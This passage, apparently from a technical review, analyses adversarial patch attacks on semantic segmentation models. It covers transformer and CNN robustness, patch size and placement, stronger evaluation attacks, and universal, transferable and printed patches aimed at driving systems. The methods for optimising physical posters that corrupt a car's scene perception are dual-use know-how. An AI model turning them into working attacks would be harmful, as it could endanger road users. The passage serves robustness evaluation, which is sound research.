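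### Why other studies found global attention safer

Mao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. According to Yuan and colleagues, Mao's group found that Swin's local attention made classifiers *less* robust than global attention did when the attacker could change every pixel slightly. Fu and colleagues saw the same tendency in whole-image attacks.

Yuan and colleagues reply that both the task and the attack are different. They argue that a classifier needs only some distinctive evidence, and global attention lets it use evidence from elsewhere in the image when an important region is disturbed. A segmentation model has to label every pixel, and global attention can spread a local disturbance to all of them. The argument about classifiers is the weaker one, because whole-image noise also disturbs the regions that would supply the other evidence.

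The type of attack alone may explain the reversal. When Gu and colleagues attacked classifiers with patches, Swin was about as robust as convolutional networks and DeiT was clearly less robust. Yuan and colleagues found the same order for segmentation, the task that Mao and colleagues studied.

Fu and colleagues found that whether DeiT-S or ResNet-50 was more robust depended on the strength of the patch. When the attacker could change one token by at most 8/255 per colour value, DeiT-S labelled 66.83% of images correctly and ResNet-50 labelled 51.16%. At 128/255, DeiT-S fell to 14.50% and ResNet-50 to 24.64%. The ranking reversed in a similar way when they varied how many pixels within the token the attacker could change. Attention is evidently robust to weak or scattered noise but vulnerable to strong, concentrated patterns, and an unrestricted patch is the extreme case of such a pattern.

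In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue that attention is safer when each token spreads it over many others. Their models detect defects in industrial and medical images, and their attacks slightly change the whole image. When they sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely the last layer spread its attention, the groups with the widest spread lost the least accuracy under attack. This is only a correlation, because the groups may have differed in what the scans contained.

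Their theoretical argument bounds the input change $\delta$ that produces a desired change in a layer's output. The bound has the form $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\lambda\lVert U\rVert$, where $\lambda$ comes from inverting the attention matrix and $U$ from the desired change. They expect $\lambda$ to be larger when attention is spread out, and infer that the attacker then needs a larger $\delta$. But this is only an upper bound, so a larger $\lambda$ doesn't show that the attacker needs a larger $\delta$.

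If 1,024 tokens share attention equally, a patch on 16 of them gets 1.6%, so a single layer passes on little of the patch's influence. A model with a wide receptive field and evenly spread attention could therefore be fairly safe, as long as the patch can't concentrate that attention. Nafez and colleagues consider how evenly attention is spread, while Yuan and colleagues consider how far it reaches. A patch attack exploits the model's ability to turn a broad, even average into a narrow one. Defences that cap the attention any one token can receive rely on the same reasoning.

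To measure how much of the damage comes from changed attention weights, one could record a segmentation model's weights on the clean image, force the model to reuse them on the attacked image, and count the labels that still flip. Those flips must come from the values or the decoder. Yuan and colleagues do not report such a test. Their evidence makes global attention the most likely main cause of the difference between DeiT or ViT and the convolutional models, but it does not show how much of the damage comes from the weights and how much from the values.

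It is also unclear how far these results extend to newer designs. Yuan and colleagues cite Mask2Former, a segmentation model that predicts whole regions, but do not test it. For each region, its decoder attends only to the pixels it currently assigns to that region. This might stop a patch on a car from changing a building's label, but the patch might also enlarge its own region first. The image encoder of Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects without naming their class, uses windowed attention in most layers and global attention in a few. Even a few global layers would let a patch directly affect distant parts of the image, so the windows alone are no reason to expect the partial protection seen in Swin.

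## Patch size, patch position and the strength of the attack

A score such as SegFormer's 49.32% belongs to one attack, with one size of patch in one place. A model's worst-case robustness is a broader matter: how much damage the best permitted patch could do at the best permitted place. For an image $x$, let $D(x,p,l)$ be the share of pixels outside the patch that the model mislabels when patch $p$ sits at location $l$. The worst case is

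$$D^*(x)=\max_{l}\,\max_{p}\,D(x,p,l)$$

Finding this maximum by trial is impractical. A 150 × 150 patch fits into a 512 × 512 image at 363 × 363 = 131,769 positions. Running a 400-step attack at each position would take almost 53 million forward and backward passes per image, and any of those attacks might still miss the best patch for its position.

Every patch that an attack finds satisfies $D(x,p,l)\le D^*(x)$, so the measured damage is a lower bound on the worst case. If the best patch could flip 90% of the labels and a weak attack flips 20%, the model seems to keep 80% of its labels when it is guaranteed to keep only 10%. An upper bound on the damage requires a proof that covers all patches, which certified defences provide.

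### Larger patches

Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the patch on an undefended SegFormer, using DAG as the attack. The table gives the mIoU between the model's prediction and the attacker's target, so higher numbers mean more damage. The patch's share of the image is calculated for an image of 512 × 512 pixels.

| Side of the patch | Share of the image | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
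| 100 pixels | 3.8% | 31.69 | 18.24 |
| 125 pixels | 6.0% | 40.96 | 29.88 |
| 150 pixels | 8.6% | 49.32 | 40.01 |
| 175 pixels | 11.7% | 55.55 | 48.92 |

The direction of the trend is expected because extra area can't weaken the best attack on the whole label map. An attacker with a larger square could always reproduce the smaller patch inside it and fill the rest with the picture's own pixels. Under Permute, the gain from extra area shrinks as the patch grows. Each additional thousand pixels adds about 1.6 points between the first two sizes, 1.2 between the next two and 0.8 between the last two.

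The extra area hidden by a bigger patch can't explain much of the rise. The covered share grows by only 8 points, while the scores grow by 24 and 31. There is also no particular reason why a plain square covering part of a street would make the model label the sky "sink".

The smallest patch in the sweep is well above the 1% patch that Yatsura and colleagues put on a car window, and the curve is too bent to extrapolate to smaller patches with any confidence. A separate Cityscapes experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that small patches can still cause many errors when the attacker doesn't need a particular wrong label. An untargeted 100 × 100 patch in the bottom right corner reduced mIoU against the true labels from 78.56% to 23.62% for SegFormer, and from 78.91% to 35.62% for UPerNet with a Swin encoder. Such a patch covers 0.5% of a street scene at full resolution, or 1.9% if each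 side of the image is halved.

### Moving the patch

The same SegFormer, attack and 150-pixel patch gave these scores at different places:

| Place | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 46.59 | 38.82 |
| Top left | 47.49 | 39.24 |
| Lower right | 48.68 | 40.12 |
| Lower left | 49.32 | 40.01 |
| Random | 50.28 | 42.76 |
| Centre | 52.39 | 46.78 |

Yuan and colleagues give the lower right corner as their default patch position, but their default result, 49.32%, appears in the row for the lower left. One of the labels is probably wrong, though the results for the two corners are so close that swapping them would make no real difference.

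Moving the patch from the worst position to the best gained the attacker 5.8 points under Permute and 8 under Strip. Enlarging the patch gained 24 and 31 points respectively, and the weakest and strongest of the ten attacks on this model differed by 18 and 24. Position therefore seems to matter less than patch size or attack strength, at least on average and for SegFormer.

That result may depend largely on the model and the targets. SegFormer's attention is global, and Permute and Strip prescribe a label for every pixel, so no corner is much closer to the targeted pixels than another. A central patch probably does better because it borders clean image on four sides instead of two, and SegFormer's early layers work mostly over short distances. If the attacker wanted to relabel one pedestrian in a model that relies mainly on nearby pixels, position could determine whether the attack works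 at all. Nakka and Salzmann's attack on a plain FCN, for example, changed none of the targeted labels from 100 pixels away.

*Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks at the centre of the image with attacks in the bottom left corner, for 14 models on Cityscapes. The measure was the share of clean accuracy that each model lost outside the attacked square. For SegFormer, attacks in the corner were nearly as harmful as attacks at the centre. The convolutional models varied more, and two of them, PSPNet and one version of BiSeNet, lost only about 0.06 and 0.05 less in the corner. A small difference may mean that the model is vulnerable everywhere, or that it loses so little at the centre that the corner can't be much better.

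Both position tests average over many images at each fixed position, which can hide differences within individual images that an attacker could exploit. For example, a patch on the left might flip 80% of the labels in one image and 20% in another, while a patch on the right does the reverse. Both positions average 50%, so position appears not to matter, but an attacker who picks the better side for each image flips 80% of the labels in both. Testing a few dozen positions per image, perhaps those where the model is least certain, would show how large this effect is.

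### One patch against many pixels

Even at a fixed position, a single patch has to attack many thousands of pixels, and the best patch for some can differ from the best patch for others. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues placed a 100 × 100 patch in the centre of a street scene and attacked road, sky and car pixels in separate runs, which produced three quite different patterns of damage. When they attacked all classes together, the result looked much like the road attack, perhaps because most of the picture is road.

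They then tried to mislabel only the cars. The first run changed the predicted labels of some car pixels. When they removed those pixels from the objective and ran the attack again, it changed the labels of others, as did a third run. Pixels that keep their labels in a single attack are therefore not necessarily robust, because the optimiser may have been changing other pixels instead.

Their evaluation method turns this into a procedure:

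1. Mark all pixels that the model labels correctly on the clean image.
2. Optimise the square to mislabel the marked pixels.
3. Record the wrong label of every marked pixel that flipped, and unmark it.
4. Start a new attack on the same square against the pixels that remain marked.
5. After a set number of attacks, merge the records into one label map, in which each pixel has its first wrong label if any attack flipped it and its original label otherwise.

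They score the merged map outside the square, because almost any attack ruins the labels inside it. If $A$ is the accuracy on those outer pixels, the relative corruption error is

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

With a 200 × 200 square patch and 50 steps per attack, SegFormer's RCE was about 0.6 after one attack and about 0.95 after five. At those values, the accuracy of a model with a clean accuracy of 80% would fall to 32% after one attack and 4% after five.

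The figure of 4% does not describe anything an attacker can do with one patch. Let $w_{ik}$ be 1 if attack $k$ mislabels pixel $i$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ pixels in all. Then

$$\max_k\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{ik}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_k w_{ik}$$

The left side is the damage from the best single attack, and the right side is the damage counted in the merged map. If three attacks each flip a different third of the image, the merged map has no correct label left, although no single patch flipped more than a third. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues state that the merged map does not come from one perturbed image. It shows how many pixels are vulnerable to *some* attack, which matters when judging whether a given spot in the scene is safe. As an estimate of $D^*$, it could be too high or too low. The 0.6 from one attack is a lower bound on $D^*$ for that set-up.

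Five attacks of 50 steps each use 250 steps in total, so a fair comparison would include one attack of 250 steps. In their tests with three attacks, more steps per attack increased the damage. They judged 50 steps enough for comparing models, although a short run may favour models that just take longer to attack.

The square was weaker than a true patch because each colour value could differ from the original picture by at most 16/255 or 32/255. A true patch can take any colours, so it could do at least as much damage. A model that withstands changes of 32/255 may therefore still fail against a patch with larger changes.

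In the transformer case that the paper highlights, three attacks on a 100 × 100 square reduced accuracy outside the square from 0.73 to 0.25 at an attack strength of 16/255 and to 0.17 at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet encoder lost much less accuracy. PSPNet lost a lot of accuracy with the 200 × 200 square, which Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute to attention mechanisms. But PSPNet has no attention, so the result fits Nakka and Salzmann's explanation better. The comparison also includes only two transformers, both sizes of SegFormer, against twelve convolutional models.

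Ordinary corruption had the opposite effect in another test, where the paper covered half of each image with corrupted squares of 256 × 256 pixels. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, SegFormer-B1 still labelled 77.7% of the clean half correctly, compared with 80.9% on clean images, while DeepLabV3 with ResNet fell from 80.6% to 58.1%. SegFormer's RCE was therefore about 0.04 with unoptimised noise over half the picture, against 0.6 with one optimised square. The test is close to the random-patch control that most patch studies omit, and it indicates that nearly all of the damage far from the patch comes from the optimisation.

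Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a SegFormer and a convolutional model, hoping to combine the two kinds of robustness. They attacked the combined model directly. At a mixing weight of 0.4, it kept most of the convolutional model's resistance to attack and was more robust to noise. The printed formula and the text are inconsistent about which model gains influence as the weight rises, so 0.4 is hard to interpret without the code.

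### What stronger attacks did to whole-image results

Two evaluations from 2023 and 2024 show how much a weak attack can overstate a model's robustness. Both let the attacker change every pixel slightly. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) introduced the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which runs Auto-PGD with three losses and keeps the worst result for the model.

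One of these losses is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the true label. If $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, it reduces to

$$\ell_{\mathrm{JS}}=\log 2+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_y\log p_y-(1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\right]$$

This loss rises from 0 when the model gives the correct label probability 1 to $\log 2$, about 0.69, when it gives that label probability 0. Its gradient fades as $p_y$ approaches zero, so pixels that are already misclassified stop dominating the total gradient. At the three pixels in the earlier table of losses, its derivatives with respect to the true logit are −0.07, −0.12 and −0.07, compared with −0.21, −0.40 and −0.95 for cross-entropy.

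The masked cross-entropy loss excludes mislabelled pixels, a rule that Gu and colleagues had rejected. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that excluded pixels can become correctly labelled again, yet masked cross-entropy gave the lowest pixel accuracy of any single attack in 11 of their 18 comparisons. Auto-PGD may be the reason, since it shortens its steps and returns to the best point found.

The remaining loss targets mIoU. A benchmark pools all images before it computes IoU, so an attacker can't minimise mIoU one picture at a time. But for each class, with $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for true positives, false positives and false negatives,

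$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\le\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The right side is the share of the class's pixels that the model classifies correctly. To lower this share in each image, the attacker can divide each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels in its class, so that a pixel from a class with a hundredth as many pixels counts a hundred times as much.

Each 300-step run starts with a limit of twice the permitted change per colour value, lowers it to 1.5 times and finishes at the permitted limit, because Croce and colleagues had seen attacks get stuck when held to the permitted limit from the start. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, it starts with the results of the best single attack and goes through the images repeatedly, switching to another attack's result wherever that lowers the pooled score.

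The table shows accuracy / mIoU on ADE20K for a small Segmenter that Croce and colleagues trained to withstand attacks. On clean images it scores 69.1 / 28.7.

| Largest change per colour value | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.4 / 17.5 | 57.3 / 17.5 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| 8/255 | 41.7 / 9.7 | 38.5 / 8.6 | 33.3 / 5.4 |
| 12/255 | 25.6 / 4.9 | 17.4 / 2.9 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

SEA used three runs of 300 steps, while the competing attacks used one. The extra runs do not fully explain its advantage, since the Jensen–Shannon run alone reduced accuracy to 34.2% at 8/255. Unlike the merged map of Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, each SEA result for an image comes from one altered image that an attacker could use, so SEA's totals are valid lower bounds on the worst-case damage.

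Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, went further and took the most damaging of ten attacks for each image. Four came from an earlier version of SEA, and two were their own attacks, which replace PGD's update with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value. The rest included DAG with two step sizes. Halmosi et al. tested 22 convolutional models whose training was meant to make them robust.

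Models trained on half clean and half attacked images scored near zero on every measure under attack. Halmosi and colleagues tested one of them, DDC-AT, with its developers' weights. On Cityscapes, with a DeepLabv3 architecture, its clean mIoU was 49.63%, averaged image by image. DAG with a step of 0.001 reduced this to 45.29%, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have called the model robust. The mIoU fell to 20.80% under DAG with a step of 0.003, to 0.73% under the most effective of SEA's losses, and to 0.02% under all ten attacks together. DAG was at a disadvantage here because it does not enforce the 8/255 limit itself, so the evaluators had to clip its result.

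No single attack was the strongest in every case. On two models trained only on attacked images, the strongest single attacks reduced the scores to 17.15% and 23.11%. Choosing the most damaging of ten attacks for each image lowered both scores by another 1.3 points.

The choice of average mattered even more. For one of Croce and colleagues' trained models, mIoU under attack was 32.79% when Halmosi and colleagues pooled each class over all images, but 13.20% when they averaged over images. The attacks had erased small objects from the segmentation and left large ones in place. If one image has a bird of 90,000 pixels and another has a bird of 1,000, erasing only the small bird gives a pooled IoU for birds of 98.9%, but an average of 50% over the two images.

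More recent results still depend heavily on the attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found Mask2Former marginally more robust than other models under 20 steps of PGD, but concluded that it was merely harder to attack. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), images optimised on an FCN reduced SegFormer's Cityscapes mIoU to 36.65% with SegPGD and to 27.81% with an attack that used momentum. Both attacks reduced the FCN's own mIoU to under 3%.

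### Applying the lesson to patches

The rule of keeping the worst result per image can be applied to patches unchanged. Yuan and colleagues optimised patches with ten attacks but report a separate average for each. Picking the most damaging patch for each image could only raise the top SegFormer score of 58.43%. Trying each attack at five positions would take 50 runs of 400 steps, or 20,000 forward and backward passes, per image. That is a lot of computation for all 2,000 validation images but manageable for a sample.

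SEA's shrinking limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent for patches, because a patch can already use the full colour range. An attacker could instead start with a larger square and trim it to the permitted size. None of the studies compared here tests this idea or SEA's losses on patches. Averaging mIoU over images would give more weight to small objects that the patch covers, so the score should exclude the covered pixels.

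Those results are a reason to distrust low damage scores more than high ones, although the near-zero scores do not carry over to patch attacks, because those attackers could alter every token directly. DAG's 74.57% on Segmenter stands whatever other attacks achieve, but a better attack might raise the 5.86% on UPerNet with ConvNeXt. On SegFormer, replacing DAG with the AutoAttack adaptation added 9 points. The same gain on ConvNeXt would leave its score far below Segmenter's but would close more than half of the 15-point gap to UPerNet with Swin. The evidence that convolutional encoders resist patches better than windowed attention is therefore weaker than the evidence that both resist them better than global attention.

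## Patches that work on many images, other models and physical scenes

Most of the attacks described so far tailor a patch to one image, one position and one model, then insert it with exact pixel values. An attacker who wants to mislead passing cars with a poster needs a patch that works on unseen images and an unfamiliar model, even after being printed and photographed.

### Three averages

In the image-specific case, the attacker looks for the patch $p$ that maximises the loss $L(f(A(x,p,l)),y)$ for one image $x$ with labels $y$, one model $f$ and one location $l$. To meet the harder demands, the attacker lets the image, the model or the patch's appearance vary at random and maximises the average loss:

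$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(t,l)\sim T}\;L\big(f(A(x,t(p),l)),\,y\big)$$

Averaging over images $D$ gives a universal patch. Averaging over models $\mathcal{F}$ is meant to make the patch transfer to models outside $\mathcal{F}$, and averaging over transformations $t$ and locations $l$ prepares it for printing and photography. Most papers include only one or two of these averages.

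Averaging has a price. Writing $L(x,p)$ for the loss on image $x$,

$$\max_p\,\mathbb{E}_x\,L(x,p)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\max_p L(x,p)$$

The best single patch for a set of images can't do more damage on average than the best patch for each image. The same is true across models and transformations. The attacker also optimises the patch on only a sample, perhaps a few hundred photographs and one or two models, so it can overfit. A fair test needs new photographs, a model not used in the optimisation, or a printed patch.

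Averaging the loss over random transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for classifiers and Brown and colleagues used for their toaster patch. In each iteration, the attacker draws a batch of images and picks a random size, position, rotation and brightness for the patch in each image. The attacker then transforms the patch, pastes it in, and back-propagates the loss through the model and the transformation to the original patch. The mean of these gradients over the batch estimates the gradient of the expected loss.

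For example, a patch of black and white columns, each one pixel wide, turns plain grey when photographed from twice the distance, because each pixel of the photograph averages a black column and a white one. Such stripes don't help the attack on the half-size copies in an EOT batch, so the optimisation moves towards coarser patterns that survive shrinking.

EOT optimizes a patch only for the transformations it samples. A billboard's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so random scaling between 80% and 120% covers a 1.5-fold range of distances, say from 20 to 30 metres. The patch may still work at 60 metres, but the attacker didn't optimize it for that distance.

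### Remote targets

*IPatch* (Mirsky, 2023) combined the averages over images and transformations with a remote target. The patch sits at the side of the picture and is meant to make the model predict, for instance, a sidewalk in the middle of the road. The loss covers only a small region around the target, so that predictions for the rest of the scene don't affect the optimisation. Mirsky posted a first version in 2021 and describes the attack as the first adversarial patch for segmentation models.

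Large random shifts made the attack hard to optimise, so Mirsky began with a narrow range of positions and widened it by a pixel each time the attack reached a set success rate. In a test on 70,000 street images, this schedule covered the full range of positions after an hour and soon outperformed ordinary EOT by 35%.

The main experiments used CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, and 37 combinations of convolutional encoders and decoders. Mirsky optimised one universal patch per class, 50 to 80 pixels wide, to work at random positions in the lower right quarter of images about 480 pixels wide. On new images, the "tree" patch succeeded 98% of the time (printed in the paper as "0.98%", evidently a slip) and the "building" patch 25%. Image-specific patches had succeeded 50% and 65% of the time, respectively.

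The result for trees is consistent with the inequality, which only rules out a universal patch beating the best image-specific ones. The 50% came from image-specific runs that Mirsky stopped after three minutes, when many patches were still improving. Mirsky gave the universal patches 4 to 24 hours.

A bigger reservation about all of these numbers is that Mirsky deliberately did not clip the patch to valid pixel values, to study how far a local change can reach. Its colours could be brighter than white or darker than black, so nobody could print the patch or save it faithfully as an ordinary image file. The headline success rate, up to 93% on average depending on the model, therefore applies to an attacker outside the threat model used here. Mirsky leaves clipped patches to future work.

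Patches made for one model succeeded on the other models in 11% to 37% of cases according to the paper's results section, although its introduction gives a maximum of 25.3%. Mirsky argues that some frame will probably fool the model because a car's camera processes at least 30 frames per second. An 11% success rate would give a 97% chance of at least one error per second if frames were independent, but successive frames are nearly identical. A driving system that compares frames could also ignore an error that lasts a thirtieth of a second.

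### From Cityscapes to a printed poster

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches in digital images, in a simulator and on a street. They attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks designed for speed, and added PSPNet for the digital test. They optimised each patch on 250 Cityscapes training images, using their own reweighted loss, and tested it on all 500 validation images. During optimisation with EOT, they varied the patch's size between 80% and 120% and moved it from the centre by up to half its width and height. Without EOT, they kept it at the centre.

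The table gives mIoU in per cent for the smallest and largest patches, which cover 2.1% and 8.6% of the image. Each cell lists the values for a random patch, a patch optimised with EOT and one optimised without it.

| Model | 150 × 300 pixels | 300 × 600 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 70 / 58 / 54 | 60 / 38 / 28 |
| BiSeNet | 63 / 45 / 39 | 54 / 19 / 5 |
| DDRNet | 73 / 65 / 55 | 65 / 45 / 9 |
| PSPNet | 76 / 42 / 33 | 67 / 1 / 0 |

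A universal patch can thus ruin a convolutional network's segmentation almost completely. PSPNet was the most affected here, but Mirsky found it the least susceptible of five architectures to a remote, targeted patch. How models rank in susceptibility may therefore depend on the attack.

The patches without EOT also worked on unseen images, and did so better than those with EOT. Evidently, averaging over a few hundred photographs is enough to make a patch universal, and in digital tests the random sizes and positions only make optimisation harder.

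In the CARLA driving simulator, EOT patches had a larger effect than patches without EOT, reversing the earlier order. Nesti and colleagues placed billboards of 3.75 × 7.5 metres in a virtual town, attached the patches to them and rendered the scene from a moving car. They had retrained the three fast networks on simulated images. Across three scenes and three networks, patches without EOT lowered mIoU by 0.4 points on average compared with a random patch, and never by more than 2 points. EOT patches lowered it by 4.7 points on average.

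Nesti and colleagues did slightly better with what they call a scene-specific attack. They took the camera and billboard positions from the simulator, calculated exactly how the billboard would appear in each training image, and warped the patch to fit. The average loss rose to 5.7 points. BiSeNet in one scene and DDRNet in another lost 13 points each, but most cases lost 6 or fewer. An attacker would need a geometric model of a real street to do the same there.

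Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, repeated the digital tests without counting the pixels under the patch. ICNet scores 78% on clean images. With the largest random patch, used as a control, it scored 60% in the earlier paper but 75% in the later one, so most of the apparent damage from the random patch came from the pixels it covered. The EOT patch still lowered ICNet's score to 43%, so the optimised patch also damaged predictions outside the area it covered.

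They also split the patch into two with the same total area. Two large patches brought ICNet down to 21%, but on BiSeNet a single patch did more damage at the small and medium sizes. In CARLA they used two full-size billboards, and the scene-specific attack lowered mIoU by about 7 points on average, compared with about 1 point for ordinary EOT. Optimizing patches with random placement may work poorly for two billboards whose relative position depends on the street's geometry.

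For the physical test, the group collected 1,000 images by driving through its city with a dashboard camera, then optimised an EOT patch on ICNet. Two extra loss terms favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. The group printed the patch as a 1 × 2 metre poster and filmed it from an approaching car.

The optimised poster changed the labels of a sizeable area around it, but a printed random patch did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect grew as the car came closer. Neither paper gives an mIoU for this test, because the footage had no ground-truth labels. Rossolini and colleagues whited out the poster in each frame, ran the model again and counted how many labels outside the poster changed. This isolates the poster's influence well, but it can't show whether either label was correct.

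The test used one poster, one network and a few stretches of road. The group say that doing more was hard because they needed a quiet corner where the model worked well on ordinary footage, large rigid prints are expensive, and the light changes during the day. Kontár and Horváth had even less variety in their experiment, which made a model label a cylinder as a cube. They optimised their patch in simulation, with small shifts in position and noise in its intensity.

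A successful patch may also be detectable from the activations it causes inside the network. Rossolini and colleagues built a detector that flags unusually large activations at one layer. When they optimised patches both to attack ICNet and to evade the detector, the patches that evaded it did little more harm than random ones. The physical poster caused weaker activations and less damage than the digital patches, and the group suggest a lower detection threshold for real scenes.

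The networks tested with the posters are all mainly convolutional, so the results don't show how a transformer would respond or whether physical patches are a minor problem for segmentation in general. Rossolini and colleagues mention "self-attention modules" in BiSeNet, but these rescale whole feature channels and don't let one place in the image attend to another. A transformer could spread the influence of the same poster much further. But printing, blur and distance degrade the pattern before it reaches any model, so a transformer wouldn't necessarily suffer the full effect of a digital patch.

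### Seven models and seven patches

None of these attacks uses the average over models. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without it in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They optimised one universal patch for each of seven models and tested every patch on every model. Six of the models are convolutional, including the small, medium and large versions of PIDNet, another fast network, and the seventh is SegFormer.

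Shekhar and colleagues call their method a variant of EOT, but they rescale, crop and flip only the photograph, then paste the unaltered patch at its centre. They consider this more realistic because views vary and the attack should work in its standard form. But the apparent size and angle of a poster in the street change with the view, like those of everything around it. Their patches are universal across images, and the optimisation does not prepare them to be photographed.

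Every patch measured 200 × 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. The table gives mIoU in per cent on the validation images. Its last column shows the lowest mIoU under any of the six patches from other models.

| Model | Random patch | Its own patch | Most harmful other patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 86.52 | 77.91 | 86.29 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19 | 73.16 | 86.13 |
| PIDNet-L | 89.96 | 79.14 | 89.82 |
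| ICNet | 65.55 | 62.04 | 65.38 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10 | 65.05 | 71.15 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44 | 29.91 | 68.44 |
| SegFormer | 81.18 | 44.91 | 80.97 |

No patch lowered another model's score by more than 0.23 points compared with random noise. Patches failed to transfer even between versions of PIDNet, which share a design and differ mainly in size. The patch made for SegFormer lowered SegFormer's score by 36 points but had almost no effect on the convolutional networks, four of which scored slightly higher with it than with the random patch.

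The models may still share a weakness. Shekhar and colleagues used an objective that did not reward patches for exploiting one, and a patch that exploits details of one network's weights is presumably easier to find. The whole-image perturbations that carried over from an FCN to SegFormer show that transfer between these families is possible, at least when the attacker can alter every pixel.

SegFormer lost far more than the PIDNets, which fits the view that global attention makes a model vulnerable, but BiSeNetV2, which has no global attention, lost slightly more than SegFormer. The training also differed. To fit SegFormer into memory, Shekhar and colleagues trained its patch on one image at a time for 15 epochs, whereas they trained the patches for the convolutional networks on six at a time for 30 epochs. With 2,975 training images, SegFormer's patch received about 44,600 updates and each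 of the others about 14,900. Shekhar and colleagues report that the curves for the convolutional networks had levelled off, so the extra updates may not matter much, but equal numbers of updates would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

The example images show more about transformers than the averages do. SegFormer mislabeled sky and vegetation as "building" at the left and top of the image, far from the central patch, while the convolutional networks erred mostly around the patch. There is only one image per model, but the examples show that even a universal patch can cause errors far from itself, as image-specific patches can.

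### Adding a second model

Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, averaged over models in the objective. They optimised a single patch, again 200 × 200 pixels, on SegFormer and PIDNet-S, then tested it on these two and on four convolutional networks not used in the optimisation. They ran 20 epochs of 300 random Cityscapes images each, with seven attack iterations and random scaling, rotation and shifts, as in EOT.

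First, they chose where to put the patch. They ran SegFormer on clean images and computed the entropy of its class probabilities at each pixel, which is high where the model is uncertain between classes. "Pole" had the highest average entropy of the 19 classes. In each image, they slightly widened the areas predicted as poles, kept the fifth of the possible positions with the highest entropy, and picked one at random.

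For the first ten epochs they attacked SegFormer alone, assuming that transformers are easier to destabilise. They describe a cross-entropy loss in which pixels that SegFormer labels correctly on the clean image count more than the others. But the printed formula gives correct pixels the weight $1-\gamma$ and incorrect ones $\gamma$, so the listed setting of $\gamma=0.7$ would favour the incorrect pixels. Either the formula or the setting contains an error, or this stage did the reverse of what the text describes.

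In the remaining ten epochs, they averaged the loss over both models. They gave a weight of 0.7 to pixels whose predictions the patch had already shifted by more than the average amount, and 0.3 to the rest. This is the opposite of concentrating on pixels where the attack has not yet succeeded.

Two models can also pull the patch in opposite directions. If brightening a pixel raises SegFormer's loss by 1 and lowers PIDNet-S's by 1, the average gradient is zero and the pixel stays as it is. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards a high cosine similarity between the two gradients:

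$$L_{\mathrm{align}}=-\cos\big(\nabla_p L_{\mathrm{SegFormer}},\,\nabla_p L_{\mathrm{PIDNet}}\big)$$

The alignment term in the loss steers the search towards patches where a single update to the patch harms both PIDNet-S and SegFormer. It lowered PIDNet-S's score by a further 4.7 points and the scores of the four unseen networks by 2.2 to 3.4, but SegFormer's by only 0.3. Smaller terms in the loss draw SegFormer's attention to the patch, break up the outlines of objects and suppress pixel noise.

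The table gives mIoU in per cent. The last two columns differ only in the placement strategy.

| Model | Clean | Random patch | OmniPatch, centre | OmniPatch, near poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer (used in training) | 74.3 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| PIDNet-S (used in training) | 87.0 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.8 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 66.9 | 64.1 |
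| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 60.4 |

The paper reports the drops as percentages of the starting score, 8.83% for SegFormer and 16.05% for PIDNet-S. These are equal to drops of 6.6 and 14.0 mIoU points.

Transfer to the four unseen networks improves on Shekhar and colleagues' result, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Aggarwal and colleagues don't specify where they put the random patch. Its scores match those of Shekhar and colleagues' *central* random patch to within about 0.01 points on four of the five shared networks, which suggests that it was also at the centre. If so, it is the wrong control for a patch near poles. Any opaque square near poles hides them, and probably some of the traffic signs and lights attached to them. Each of these small classes counts as much in mIoU as the road.

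Moving the patch from the centre to the poles increased the drop in mean IoU by 3 to 10 points, and occlusion is unlikely to explain all of that. Even if the IoU for poles fell by 20 points, the mean over 19 classes would fall by only about one. Placing a grey square near the poles would show how much occlusion contributes. Without that test, the column for the centre is the safer estimate, and there the unseen networks lost about 4 points each compared with the random patch.

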